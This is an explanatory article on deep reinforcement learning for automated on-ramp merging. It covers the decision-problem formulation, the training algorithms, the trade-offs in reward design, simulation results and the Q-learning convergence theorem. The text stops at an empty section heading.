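# Deep reinforcement learning for merging vehicles and its missing convergence guarantees

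## What does a vehicle have to decide when it merges?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network picks actions, each action receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that it picks better-rewarded actions more often. Since at least 2017, researchers have applied the method to automated vehicles that merge into traffic from a ramp, training them mostly in simulation. The trained vehicles often merge quickly and smoothly. However, the method generally lacks a convergence guarantee, which is a proof that learning approaches a stated solution under stated conditions. Q-learning with a table, an older and simpler method, has one. How much the missing guarantee matters for a merging car depends on what the car has to do on the ramp.

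### The manoeuvre

An on-ramp merge starts in a lane that is about to end. Such places are common bottlenecks for congestion and accidents, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *HCOMC*. As the ego vehicle (the vehicle controlled by the policy under discussion) accelerates along the ramp, it has to pick a gap on the main road, bring its speed close to that of the traffic, reach the merge point while the gap is there, and steer in. A badly matched speed can still cause a collision just after the entry. *Formulation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture Toward Autonomous Driving for On-Ramp Merge* (Wang and Chan, 2017) reduces the scene to three vehicles, the merging one and those at the front and rear of the gap.

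The shape of the ramp determines how much time a vehicle has to merge. A parallel-type ramp runs alongside the main road for a stretch, and the vehicle can cross at any point along it, while a taper-type ramp meets the main road only at its end. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the taper type at freeway speed. Their vehicle starts 100 metres before the merge point at 50 to 60 mph and can brake at up to 4.5 m/s². At a steady 60 mph, it reaches the merge point in under four seconds. It needs 80 metres to stop from that speed, so it must start braking within about three quarters of a second to stop short of the main road.

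Wang and Chan point out that the driver at the rear of the gap may slow down or change lanes to let the ego vehicle in, or may speed up to keep it out. If the ego vehicle hurries into a closing gap, it risks hitting another vehicle or forcing the driver behind to brake hard.

In a town, a car can often stop and wait before joining the main road, but Lin and colleagues warn that stopping is dangerous on a freeway. A stopped car must enter fast traffic from rest. At 2.6 m/s², the highest acceleration in their simulation, it needs about 11 seconds and 160 metres to reach 65 mph. A main-road car at 65 mph covers twice that distance in the same time, so unless somebody brakes, the nearest car behind must start more than 160 metres back. In their moderate traffic, a new car appeared every two seconds on average, so cars travelling at 65 mph would be about 58 metres apart.

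A collision in Sunnyvale, California, involved the same hazard at low speed. At 2:58 pm on 24 August 2018, an Apple test car in autonomous mode was preparing to merge from Kifer Road on to Lawrence Expressway South, according to the accident report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Autonomous Test Vehicle Involved in Accident on August 24* (2018). It had slowed to less than 1 mph and was waiting for a safe gap when a Nissan Leaf hit it from behind at about 15 mph, Insurance Journal (2018) reported. Both cars were damaged and nobody was hurt. An Apple spokesman would not discuss whether the trailing car was at fault, according to a Reuters story archived as the AI Incident Database's *Apple Lexus RX 450h self-driving test car rear-ended during road testing*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has archived its collision reports from before 2019 and releases them only on request. The collision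 shows that a car can keep clear of the traffic it is trying to join and still obstruct the traffic behind it. It isn't evidence for or against learned policies, because Apple did not explain how its software determined that the car should wait.

### The merge as a decision problem

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers write the merge as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on the action. The version by Lin and colleagues has these parts:

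- The *state* describes the situation at one moment. Theirs consists of eleven numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle, and the position and speed of two vehicles ahead of it and two behind.
- The *action* is what the vehicle does next, here a single acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s².
- The *transition* is the rule that produces the next state. A traffic simulator supplies it in steps of 0.1 seconds.
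- The *reward* is the number that follows each step. A completed merge earns 1, a collision −1 and a stop −0.5. Smaller penalties apply to jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting), to making the car behind brake, and to sitting off-centre in the gap.
- The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and here 0.99, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. A completed merge 8 seconds away counts for $0.99^{80}$, or about 0.45. At 12 seconds it counts for 0.30, so dawdling costs something.

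A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the vehicle observes to an action. Learning means searching for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible, and many algorithms do it by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action $a$ in a state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the vehicle takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_{k}\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

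Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now. Suppose that in some state on the ramp, accelerating has a Q-value of 0.4 and braking has a Q-value of 0.3. A vehicle that picks the action with the highest Q-value accelerates. Picking this way at every step is the best policy if the Q-values are the true values for the best possible policy, but wrong Q-values can lead the vehicle to pick the wrong manoeuvre.

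The designer chooses which actions the vehicle can take and how it is rewarded. Wang and Chan include steering in the action. *Z-Merge* (2025) combines discrete and continuous control decisions. *CARGO* (2026), a framework for several cooperating automated vehicles, penalizes a vehicle for nearing the end of the ramp. A vehicle that has travelled a distance $C$ along a ramp of length $L$ receives a reward of $-\exp[-(C-L)^2/\sigma^2]$. For a small $\sigma$, this is close to zero at the start of the ramp and falls to −1 at its end. A larger $\sigma$ makes the penalty set in earlier.

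### What the vehicle cannot observe

Sensors can measure where another car is and how fast it moves, but not whether its driver means to yield. Aradi (2020), in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore treats driving as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the vehicle observes only part of the state, and it can keep a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state consistent with its observations. A vehicle on a ramp has little time to form this belief. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists the short decision horizon and the need to estimate each driver's willingness to yield among the features of the problem.

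*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) measures how much this hidden information helps. It gives every simulated driver a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. A driver yields if the ego vehicle's time to the merge point is less than $c$ times her own. With $c=1$ she yields whenever the ego vehicle would arrive first, and with $c=0.5$ only if it would arrive in less than half her time. With $c=0$ she ignores it until it crosses the merge point, though from the ramp she can look like the other drivers at first.

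A merging vehicle can gradually infer how cooperative other drivers are from how they move. At each step, a filter predicts how a fully cooperative driver and an uncooperative one would have moved, compares both predictions with the actual movement, and raises the probability of the driver type that matches better. Bouton and colleagues tested each policy in 1,000 dense-traffic scenarios, in which gaps could be under 2 metres. A policy that received only positions and speeds collided in 2 per cent of them, compared with around 0.6 per cent for policies that also received the true cooperation level or the filter's estimate of it.

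The estimate worked about as well as the true value, which is encouraging, but the test was favorable because the filter used the same driver model that controlled the simulated cars. Bouton and colleagues concede that this model may not match human driving precisely.

### Rules, prediction, or trial and error

Engineers have three main ways of choosing the ego vehicle's actions. They can write rules by hand, such as accepting any gap above a certain length. These rules are easy to understand, but Wang and Chan object that they may fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Model predictive control (MPC) predicts the other vehicles' movements over the next few seconds and uses optimisation to find the ego trajectory that best limits discomfort, delay and closeness to other vehicles. It carries out the start of that trajectory, then plans again. Its weakness is that the predictions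 can be wrong. Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the drive, when it trains a policy. The policy learns from experience how other drivers react, without an explicit model of them, but it may be unprepared for traffic that differs from its training.

*Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (Lubars, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compares a learned policy with an MPC planner on the same simulated ramp, with 4,000 attempts each per traffic setting. In heavy traffic the learned policy took 25.0 seconds on average and the planner 29.8, and the learned policy's mean jerk was about a third of the planner's. However, the learned policy crashed in nine of those attempts (0.225 per cent). Across all five traffic settings, the learned policies crashed in 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of attempts, while the planner never crashed. Lubars and colleagues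 had tuned the planner over hundreds of configurations and kept one that always completed the merge, and they reported the best of three learned policies per setting, so neither method was at a disadvantage.

The planner in that comparison predicted the other cars' movements without allowing for their reactions to the ego vehicle. Newer planners try to account for those reactions. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes one that infers whether an approaching driver will yield and delays the merge if not. It had no collisions in 20 runs, while two comparison methods collided in 10 and 25 per cent of runs. The slowest of the three methods had the 10 per cent collision rate, so going slowly did not ensure safety. But 20 runs are very few. A method that crashes once in ten merges would still complete 20 merges without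 a crash about one time in eight.

### Simulators and recorded traffic

Most of the figures in this field come from a few simulators. Aradi describes SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) as the most popular choice for traffic. It moves every car by a simple driver model. Lin and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car in front. SUMO runs fast, which suits a method that needs millions of steps, but it gives the policy exact positions and speeds and doesn't model imperfect sensors. Z-Merge links SUMO to MOSAIC, which simulates the radio messages between vehicles and roadside units. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) cites Leurent's highway-env (2018), a lighter simulator built for decision-making research. CARLA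 renders streets in three dimensions and offers configurable sensors.

Some experiments use recordings of real traffic. NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is a US government collection of vehicle trajectories that researchers extracted from video of roads such as Interstate 80 in California. *RACE-SM* (2024) cites an earlier learned merging policy with a collision rate of 4.2 per cent on this data. The recordings capture how people drive, but if an experimenter simply replays them, the recorded cars cannot respond to the ego vehicle. A replayed car will not open a gap for a merging vehicle, and it will hit one that a real driver would have braked for.

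### Flat curves, proofs and safe vehicles

Papers on merging often report that training "converged", which usually means that the reward per episode stopped rising. Lin and colleagues trained each policy for 1.5 million steps and saw the reward settle. The curve they printed is for the policy with the heaviest penalty on jerk, and that policy caused collisions in testing, probably because it had learned to brake too gently. When Bouton and colleagues trained directly in dense traffic, learning settled on a policy that avoided collisions by standing still on the ramp and never merging.

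A mathematician can prove that an algorithm converges before anyone trains anything with it. The proof specifies the conditions for convergence and the solution that learning approaches, but not necessarily how quickly, so an algorithm with a proof can still have an unsteady learning curve after a million steps. Lin and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network for the policy and another for its Q-values. They write that DDPG "may converge to different sub-optimal policies each time".

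A vehicle's safety depends on how it behaves in traffic, and even the best policy for a given reward can behave unsafely. For example, a vehicle might have to choose between stopping and trying a gap with a 60 per cent chance of collision. Under the rewards used by Lin and colleagues, ignoring discounting and the small penalties, stopping is worth −0.5 and trying the gap is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the best policy tries the gap. Their trained policies seldom faced such a choice, and those with little or no jerk penalty had no collisions in roughly 19,000 test merges each. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that record is still compatible with a true rate of one collision in about 6,000 merges in that simulated traffic. Lin and colleagues left guaranteed safety to future work.

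A policy that rarely crashes in the traffic it was trained on can crash often in other traffic. One of Lubars and colleagues' policies, trained in traffic moving at 11 m/s, crashed in 0.55 per cent of merges at that speed. When they slowed the traffic to 7 m/s but kept the same time between cars, the gaps shrank from 8–17 metres to 3–9 metres, and the policy crashed in 85.1 per cent of attempts.

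## How is a neural network trained to merge?

A training run repeats the cycle of action, reward and adjustment millions of times. In 2019, Bouton and colleagues needed about 40 minutes and three million examples to train a merging policy this way. Their network is small and they published its settings, so their run is easy to follow.

### One training run

Each attempt at the merge, called an episode, starts with random traffic. The simulator scatters cars along a 150-metre main lane and gives each one a speed of around 5 m/s, a desired speed and a cooperation level. These cars drive for 10 to 20 seconds so their spacing becomes more realistic, and then the ego vehicle appears on the ramp.

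Every half second, the network receives eleven numbers. Three are the ego vehicle's distance to the merge point, speed and acceleration. The other eight are the positions and speeds of four neighbours: the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle, the car just behind the merge point, and the two cars that would be in front of and behind the ego vehicle if it were already on the main road. Policies that also receive the drivers' cooperation levels, or estimates of them, have four more inputs. Because the number of inputs is fixed, Lin and colleagues fill the missing places on a nearly empty road with virtual cars that drive at the speed limit at the edge of the 200-metre sensor range.

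The network passes its inputs through a layer of 64 units and a layer of 32, then outputs seven Q-values, one for each of a fixed set of actions. Five of the actions change the acceleration by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 m/s². Another brakes hard at 4 m/s², and the last sets the acceleration to zero. The ego vehicle usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes takes a random one so that the algorithm also gets data on actions that currently have low Q-values. Random actions are common at first, and their share falls to 1 per cent as training goes on.

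An episode succeeds when the ego vehicle reaches a point 50 metres beyond the merge, and fails when it collides. In testing, Bouton and colleagues also counted an attempt as a failure if it was unfinished after 50 seconds. Some designers end an episode before a crash, for instance when the ego vehicle comes too close to another car. Aradi notes that this speeds up training because the penalty arrives sooner, but warns that such rules need careful design.

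After each step, the algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state as one record in a *replay memory*. Bouton and colleagues' version holds 400,000 records. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws a small batch of records and uses it to adjust the network's weights.

### How the weights change

The algorithm in this run is deep Q-learning, usually called DQN after the deep Q-network that it trains. For each record in the batch, it computes a target, which is the value that the network should have given to the action:

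$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed the action, $s'$ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions $a'$ available there. The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for the weights of the target network, a slowly updated copy of the network in training. If the episode ended at that step, the target is simply $r$. The loss is the average squared distance between the targets and the network's present Q-values:

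$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Gradient descent then changes each weight in $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

Suppose the network gives braking a Q-value of 0.30 in some state, and braking there earns no reward and leads to a state whose best Q-value is 0.40. With Bouton and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, the target is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so the update raises the Q-value of braking from 0.30 towards 0.38. If braking had ended in a collision, the target would have been −1. Over many updates, a collision lowers the Q-value of the last action first, then that of the action before it, and eventually those of choices made much earlier on the ramp.

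The replay memory helps because successive moments of a merge are nearly identical. A network trained on them in order would fit the current episode and become less accurate on earlier ones, whereas a random batch mixes many episodes. Lin and colleagues made their memory large enough for 1.5 million records, as many as the whole training run produced, so it never discarded any. Bouton and colleagues used *prioritised replay*, which draws a record more often if the network's error on it is large.

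The target $y$ contains Q-values. If the network in training supplied them, every update would also move the target, so the algorithm takes them from a copy called the target network. Wang and Chan proposed refreshing the copy every 500 iterations. Lin and colleagues instead blend 0.1 per cent of the new weights into it at each update, so after 1,000 updates the copy reflects about 63 per cent of a lasting change in the weights. Using a copy slows the feedback between estimates and targets but does not remove it, and learning can still become unstable.

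The maximum in the target causes a further error. If two actions are both worth 0.3 but the network rates them at 0.25 and 0.35, the maximum picks 0.35. Random errors therefore tend to push the targets upwards. *Double DQN* reduces this bias by using the network in training to choose the next action and the target network to value it:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\theta^-\right)$$

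### From a list of actions to continuous acceleration

An accelerator pedal moves continuously, but DQN needs a finite list of actions. It has to find the action with the highest Q-value at every step, and with continuous acceleration that would mean searching through infinitely many actions. According to Aradi, most papers that need a finite list divide steering and acceleration into three to nine options each. A short list can make the car jerk. Longer lists slow down learning because the combinations multiply, and nine options for each control already make 81 actions.

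Wang and Chan's 2017 formulation avoided the search by giving the Q-values a shape whose highest point is easy to compute:

$$Q(s,a)=A(s)\,(B(s)-a)^2+C(s)$$

Neural networks supply $A$, $B$ and $C$. If $A(s)$ is negative, the curve is a parabola that opens downwards, and the best action is $B(s)$. A merging car might be able to speed up and enter safely ahead of another car, or slow down and enter safely behind it, but hit the other car's side if it held its speed. This parabola has only one peak, so it cannot give high values to both good choices and a low value to the one between them.

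Wang and Chan also put a long short-term memory (LSTM) network in front of the Q-network. The LSTM condenses a sequence of past observations into a compact internal state. A history of observations can show whether a driver has been closing the gap for the last two seconds, which a single snapshot of the traffic can't. Wang and Chan planned to train the LSTM on video of real merges, but their paper reports no results and leaves training and testing to later work.

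Lin and colleagues used DDPG, an algorithm that handles continuous acceleration with two networks. The policy network, called the *actor*, outputs a single acceleration. The Q-value network, called the *critic*, can rate any acceleration in a given state. The critic learns much as in DQN, except that the actor supplies the next action in the target, so the algorithm doesn't need to search for one. The algorithm then adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's Q-value. If the critic gives slightly harder braking a higher value in some state, the actor will brake slightly harder there next time. The actor can also drift towards an action that the critic overrates. Lin and colleagues, who say they were the first to use DDPG for merging, added small random noise to the actor's output so that training would try different accelerations.

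Soft actor-critic (SAC) also trains an actor and critics from a replay memory, but its actor returns a probability distribution over accelerations, usually as a mean and a spread. The policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\left(r_k+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_k))\right)\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is large when the distribution is broad, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this bonus. The bonus makes training less likely to settle early on one habit, such as always waiting. After training, a designer can remove the randomness by using the mean. SAC also works with a list of actions. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose manoeuvres such as accelerating or changing lanes, and leaves the exact acceleration and steering angle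 to a model predictive controller.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy directly. The current policy drives for a while, and the algorithm estimates the *advantage* $\hat A_t$ of each action it took, which is how much better the action was than the average for that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. A clipping rule limits each round of changes:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

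PPO maximises this quantity. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), Yin, Kasmi and Farhi set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. With this setting, if the old policy braked with a probability of 0.20 in some state and braking turned out well, raising that probability above 0.22 in one round does not increase the quantity further. The data have to come from a recent version of the policy, so Yin and colleagues collected 2,048 decisions, trained on them five times and then collected new ones.

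| Algorithm | What the networks learn | Training data | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | A Q-value for each listed action | Replay memory | From a list |
| DDPG | One action per state, and Q-values | Replay memory | Continuous |
| SAC | A distribution over actions, and Q-values | Replay memory | Continuous or from a list |
| PPO | A distribution over actions, and the average value of each state | Recent driving only | Continuous or from a list |

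### What the reward encourages

All four algorithms pursue whatever the reward function pays for. A typical one for merging has terms for collision, speed, jerk and completion:

$$r_t=-w_c\,[\text{collision}]+w_v\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}}-w_j\frac{|j_t|}{j_{\max}}+w_m\,[\text{merge completed}]$$

A square bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The symbols $v_t$ and $j_t$ are the ego vehicle's speed and jerk, and the designer picks the four weights $w$. Not every study uses all four terms. Bouton and colleagues use only a reward of 1 for completing the merge and −1 for a collision, and rely on the discount factor to penalise delay.

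The weights imply how much danger the best policy will accept. Let $p$ be the probability that entering a gap ends in a collision, and let $u$ be the value of the alternative. Ignoring speed, jerk and discounting, entering is worth $(1-p)w_m-p\,w_c$, so the best policy enters when

$$p<\frac{w_m-u}{w_m+w_c}$$

Under Bouton and colleagues' reward, attempting a merge has a higher expected reward than never merging, which is worth 0, if the risk of collision is below 50 per cent. Lin and colleagues give −0.5 for a stop, which raises this limit to 75 per cent. Yin and colleagues give 100 for success, −50 for failure and −10,000 for a collision, so their limit is about 1.5 per cent.

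Discounting also favours merging quickly. Under Bouton and colleagues' reward, a safe merge ten seconds later is worth 0.36 times as much as one now. The best policy would therefore accept a 32 per cent risk of crashing to avoid the wait, though few passengers would. The trained policies crashed far less often than that, probably because a safer gap usually came along sooner.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend a check of this kind, which compares the risk that a reward function tolerates with the risk that people find acceptable. It is one of eight checks that they applied to published work on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions failed it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward designer could use. It also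 discusses making the collision penalty grow with the vehicle's speed at impact, whereas a flat penalty is the same for a bump at walking pace and a crash at 60 mph.

Lin and colleagues systematically varied the jerk weight, $w_j$. With no jerk penalty, the mean jerk was 5.68 m/s³. With $w_j=0.00075$ it fell by 73 per cent, to 1.52 m/s³, still without collisions. Collisions became more frequent as the weight rose further.

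The reason may be that the largest weight, 0.015, discourages hard braking however smoothly the car does it. Because the penalty is proportional to jerk, going from zero acceleration to full braking and back adds the same total penalty whether the car brakes suddenly or gradually. With their $j_{\max}$ of 3 m/s³ and steps of 0.1 seconds, that total is $30\,w_j$ before discounting. At a weight of 0.015 it is 0.45, nearly half the penalty for a collision. At 0.00075 it is about 0.02.

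Lin and colleagues' penalty for sitting off-centre in the gap is an example of *reward shaping*, which means rewarding behaviour that should lead to a good outcome as well as the outcome itself. Shaping gives the algorithm feedback at every step, but it can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. In one, a penalty for lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues advise designers to write down the true reward separately and to report the totals for both the true and the shaped reward.

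*Temporal Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crowded Lane Merging Maneuvers* (Martínez Gómez, García Daza and Sotelo Vázquez) compared two reward functions in the CARLA simulator by training a policy on each with the same PPO settings. The first function penalised collisions with a weight of 1,000, and rewarded speed and arriving at the merge point at the same time as a gap. The second penalised closeness to other cars but had no collision term. The first policy crashed in 17.82 per cent of attempts and took 22.45 seconds on average, while the second crashed in 28.71 per cent and took 16.49 seconds. The second policy's peak jerk was also about three times as high, at 10.52 m/s³ against 3.48, although its reward penalised large accelerations and the first did not.

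The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the first policy observed every car on the road and the second observed only the nearest two. The number of test attempts is also unclear. It is 500 in the results table and 100 in the text, but the percentages fit 18 and 29 collisions in 101 attempts. If there were 101 attempts, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. More training did not help. The ego vehicle learned to pick a speed and hold it whatever the other cars did.

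Li and colleagues argue that tuning the reward weights cannot ensure safety, because a policy can earn the highest total reward while giving up some safety for speed. They remove safety from the reward and set a limit on the expected safety cost instead. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weight on that cost according to whether the policy exceeds the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight. However, the limit applies to an average over many merges, so a policy can meet it and still crash in some of them.

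### Starting with easy traffic

A new policy acts almost at random, so in dense traffic most of its attempts to enter end in a crash. Under Bouton and colleagues' reward, entering has a lower expected reward than standing still when more than half of the attempts fail. This may explain why their policy learned to wait on the ramp forever when they trained it only in dense traffic.

Bouton and colleagues avoided the problem with *curriculum learning*, which starts with easy examples and makes them gradually harder. The policy first trained with 5 to 12 cars on the main lane, then in denser traffic. The dense test scenarios had 10 to 14 cars. On a nearly empty road, even a clumsy attempt often succeeds, so the network has already learned that merging brings a reward by the time it faces tight gaps. The researchers considered rewarding forward movement instead, but found the curriculum more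 practical because a more complicated reward needs more tuning.

The collision rate in the final test was about 0.6 per cent with information about cooperation and 2 per cent without it. Bouton and colleagues also tested a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible futures while it drives. When the planner had the exact driver model and every driver's true cooperation level, it never collided but often timed out. When it assumed the same cooperation level for every driver, it collided much more often than any of the learned policies. All the learned policies timed out less often than both versions of the planner. Bouton and colleagues still concluded that deployment would require an added safety mechanism.

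In *Leveraging on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Safe Decision-Making* (2021), Kherroubi, Aknine and Bacha tried a related idea at highway speed. They gave a DDPG policy a prediction of the main-road driver's intention from a separate neural network. The policy had no collisions in 8,100 simulated episodes with the prediction, and one in 8,015 without it. They write that the prediction eliminated collisions, but a difference of one collision is too small to support that claim. The driver behind had to brake hard 3 times with the prediction and 8 times without it, which could easily be chance as well. The difference in average merging speed was clearer, at 26 m/s with the prediction and 23.4 m/s without it.

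A curriculum prepares a policy only for the kinds of road it contains. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a PPO policy trained at intersections on a highway merge, without retraining it. The car left the road within the first few simulation steps in all 1,000 episodes at each of three difficulty levels. A system that combined the learned policy with model predictive control never left the road, but at the hardest level it collided in 16.7 per cent of episodes. The predictive controller alone collided in 12.2 per cent, so adding the policy learned at intersections made collisions slightly more frequent.

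### Comparing algorithms on a platoon

In August 2026, Yin and colleagues compared DQN, Double DQN and PPO on a task that closely resembles a merge. In their simulation, the inner lane of a two-lane highway is reserved for platoons, which are lines of automated vehicles that drive close together at a common speed. The ego vehicle starts in the outer lane, where half of the vehicles are automated and half have simulated human drivers, and must move in behind the last vehicle of a platoon. Its lane doesn't end as a ramp does, but the vehicle fails if it leaves the highway before joining.

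The network receives 15 numbers, mostly the speeds and distances of surrounding vehicles. Every half second it chooses between changing lanes and one of five accelerations from −2 to 2 m/s². Besides the large collision penalty, the reward includes one based on *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed. A lane change that leaves less than 2 seconds carries a 100-point penalty, which cancels the bonus for joining. Each algorithm trained for a million decisions in increasingly heavy traffic. Training took 46.8 hours for DQN, 18.9 for Double DQN and 12.1 for PPO.

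With PPO, the ego vehicle joined the platoon in more than 97.5 per cent of attempts and collided in less than 1 per cent at every traffic level. DQN and Double DQN did well in lighter traffic, but their success rates fell below 90 per cent when the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour, mainly because the ego vehicle joined in the wrong place or never joined. The vehicle also drove more cautiously with PPO, taking about 10 per cent more decisions per attempt and leaving a gap about a metre longer on average.

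Yin and colleagues credit PPO's results largely to the time-to-collision penalty. Collision rates were mostly higher without it, so the penalty probably did improve safety. But it can't explain why PPO beat DQN and Double DQN, since all three trained with it. The settings may account for part of PPO's lead, because the replay memory for the other two held only 20,000 records, 2 per cent of the decisions in a training run, and Yin and colleagues do not report trying a larger one. PPO's collision rate of just under 1 per cent is still far too high for a public road.

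### How much would a second run differ?

Every collision rate in this section comes from simulation. Lin, Kherroubi, Yin and their respective colleagues used SUMO, Martínez Gómez and colleagues used CARLA, and Bouton and colleagues used their own simulator. The simulated cars were often simpler than real ones. Lin and colleagues' vehicle carried out each acceleration command instantly, and they warn that a policy trained on such a model can do much worse with realistic vehicle dynamics.

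Training also depends on chance. A *random seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a run, including the network's initial weights, the traffic and the exploratory actions. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different policies. None of these five studies reports how many seeds it used or how much the results varied between them. Lubars and colleagues reported only the best of three.

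More test episodes do not solve this problem. Bouton and colleagues' rates correspond to about 20 collisions in 1,000 attempts without cooperation information and about 6 with it, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the test traffic. But the test measured particular trained policies, and a second training run might have narrowed or widened the gap. Lin and colleagues' results show signs of such variation, since their measurements don't change smoothly as the jerk weight rises, which they attribute to DDPG. Chance in training, as well as the penalty, may therefore have contributed to the 73 per cent reduction in jerk.

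*Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026) does report repeated runs, although its policies control ramp meters, the signals that limit how many cars enter a motorway. It covers four scenarios, each with five DDPG and five SAC policies that were trained with independent seeds and combined with model predictive control. In one scenario, the total time vehicles spent on the road network varied noticeably more with DDPG than with SAC, which fits earlier findings that DDPG is more sensitive to the seed. However, SAC's median violations of the ramp-queue limits were larger than DDPG's in two scenarios.

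## Why does Q-learning converge with a table but not always with a neural network?

A table stores one Q-value for every combination of state and action, and Q-learning changes these entries one at a time. A neural network computes all its Q-values from the same weights, so updating one also changes others. The convergence proof for the table depends on each update leaving the other entries unchanged.

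### The theorem for a table

Q-learning dates from Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry of the table part of the way towards a target:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,y,\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The target $y$ is the same as in deep Q-learning, except that the table supplies the next Q-value. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that, with probability 1, every entry approaches $Q^*(s,a)$, the Q-value under the best possible policy. Their theorem has these conditions:

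- There are finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.
- The rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\dots$ lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{i}\alpha_i=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i}\alpha_i^2<\infty$$

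The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements for step sizes. If the step sizes halved each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8), they would add up to only 1, and the initial guess would always keep a weight of about 29 per cent. A constant step size fails the other requirement because its squares add up without limit, so random outcomes keep disturbing the entry.

Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that infinitely many visits may seem a strong condition, but add that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one. They also extend the theorem to a discount factor of 1 if every episode is certain to end.

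### A merge with two entries

Suppose a car stands at the end of a ramp and can either wait or merge. Waiting costs 1 and leaves the car in the same state. Merging ends the episode. It earns 10 with probability 0.98 and costs 100, for a collision, with probability 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are

$$Q^*(\text{merge})=0.98\times 10-0.02\times 100=7.8$$

$$Q^*(\text{wait})=-1+0.9\times 7.8=6.02$$

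The best policy merges at once, with a one-in-fifty risk of a crash. Whether that risk is acceptable is a safety question, separate from convergence.

The algorithm isn't given these probabilities and learns only from the rewards, which are usually 10 and occasionally −100. The chance of no collision in 34 merges is about one half, so if learning stopped there, the table entry for merging could easily be nearly 10. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the entry is the average of all the rewards so far, with the initial guess counted as one more observation. Its typical error is still about 0.5 after 1,000 merges, but with unlimited experience the entry converges to 7.8.

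With a constant step size of 0.1, the entry for merging never settles. If it is 7.8 when a collision happens, it drops to 7.8 − 0.1 × 107.8, or about −3. The entry for waiting is still 6.02, so a car that always takes the action with the higher entry starts to wait. Each wait lowers the entry for waiting a little, because the reward for waiting is −1 and the car then faces the same choice again. The car has to wait more than 80 times before that entry falls below the one for merging. It then merges until another collision repeats the sequence, so its behaviour keeps changing even though the traffic does not.

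### Why the errors shrink

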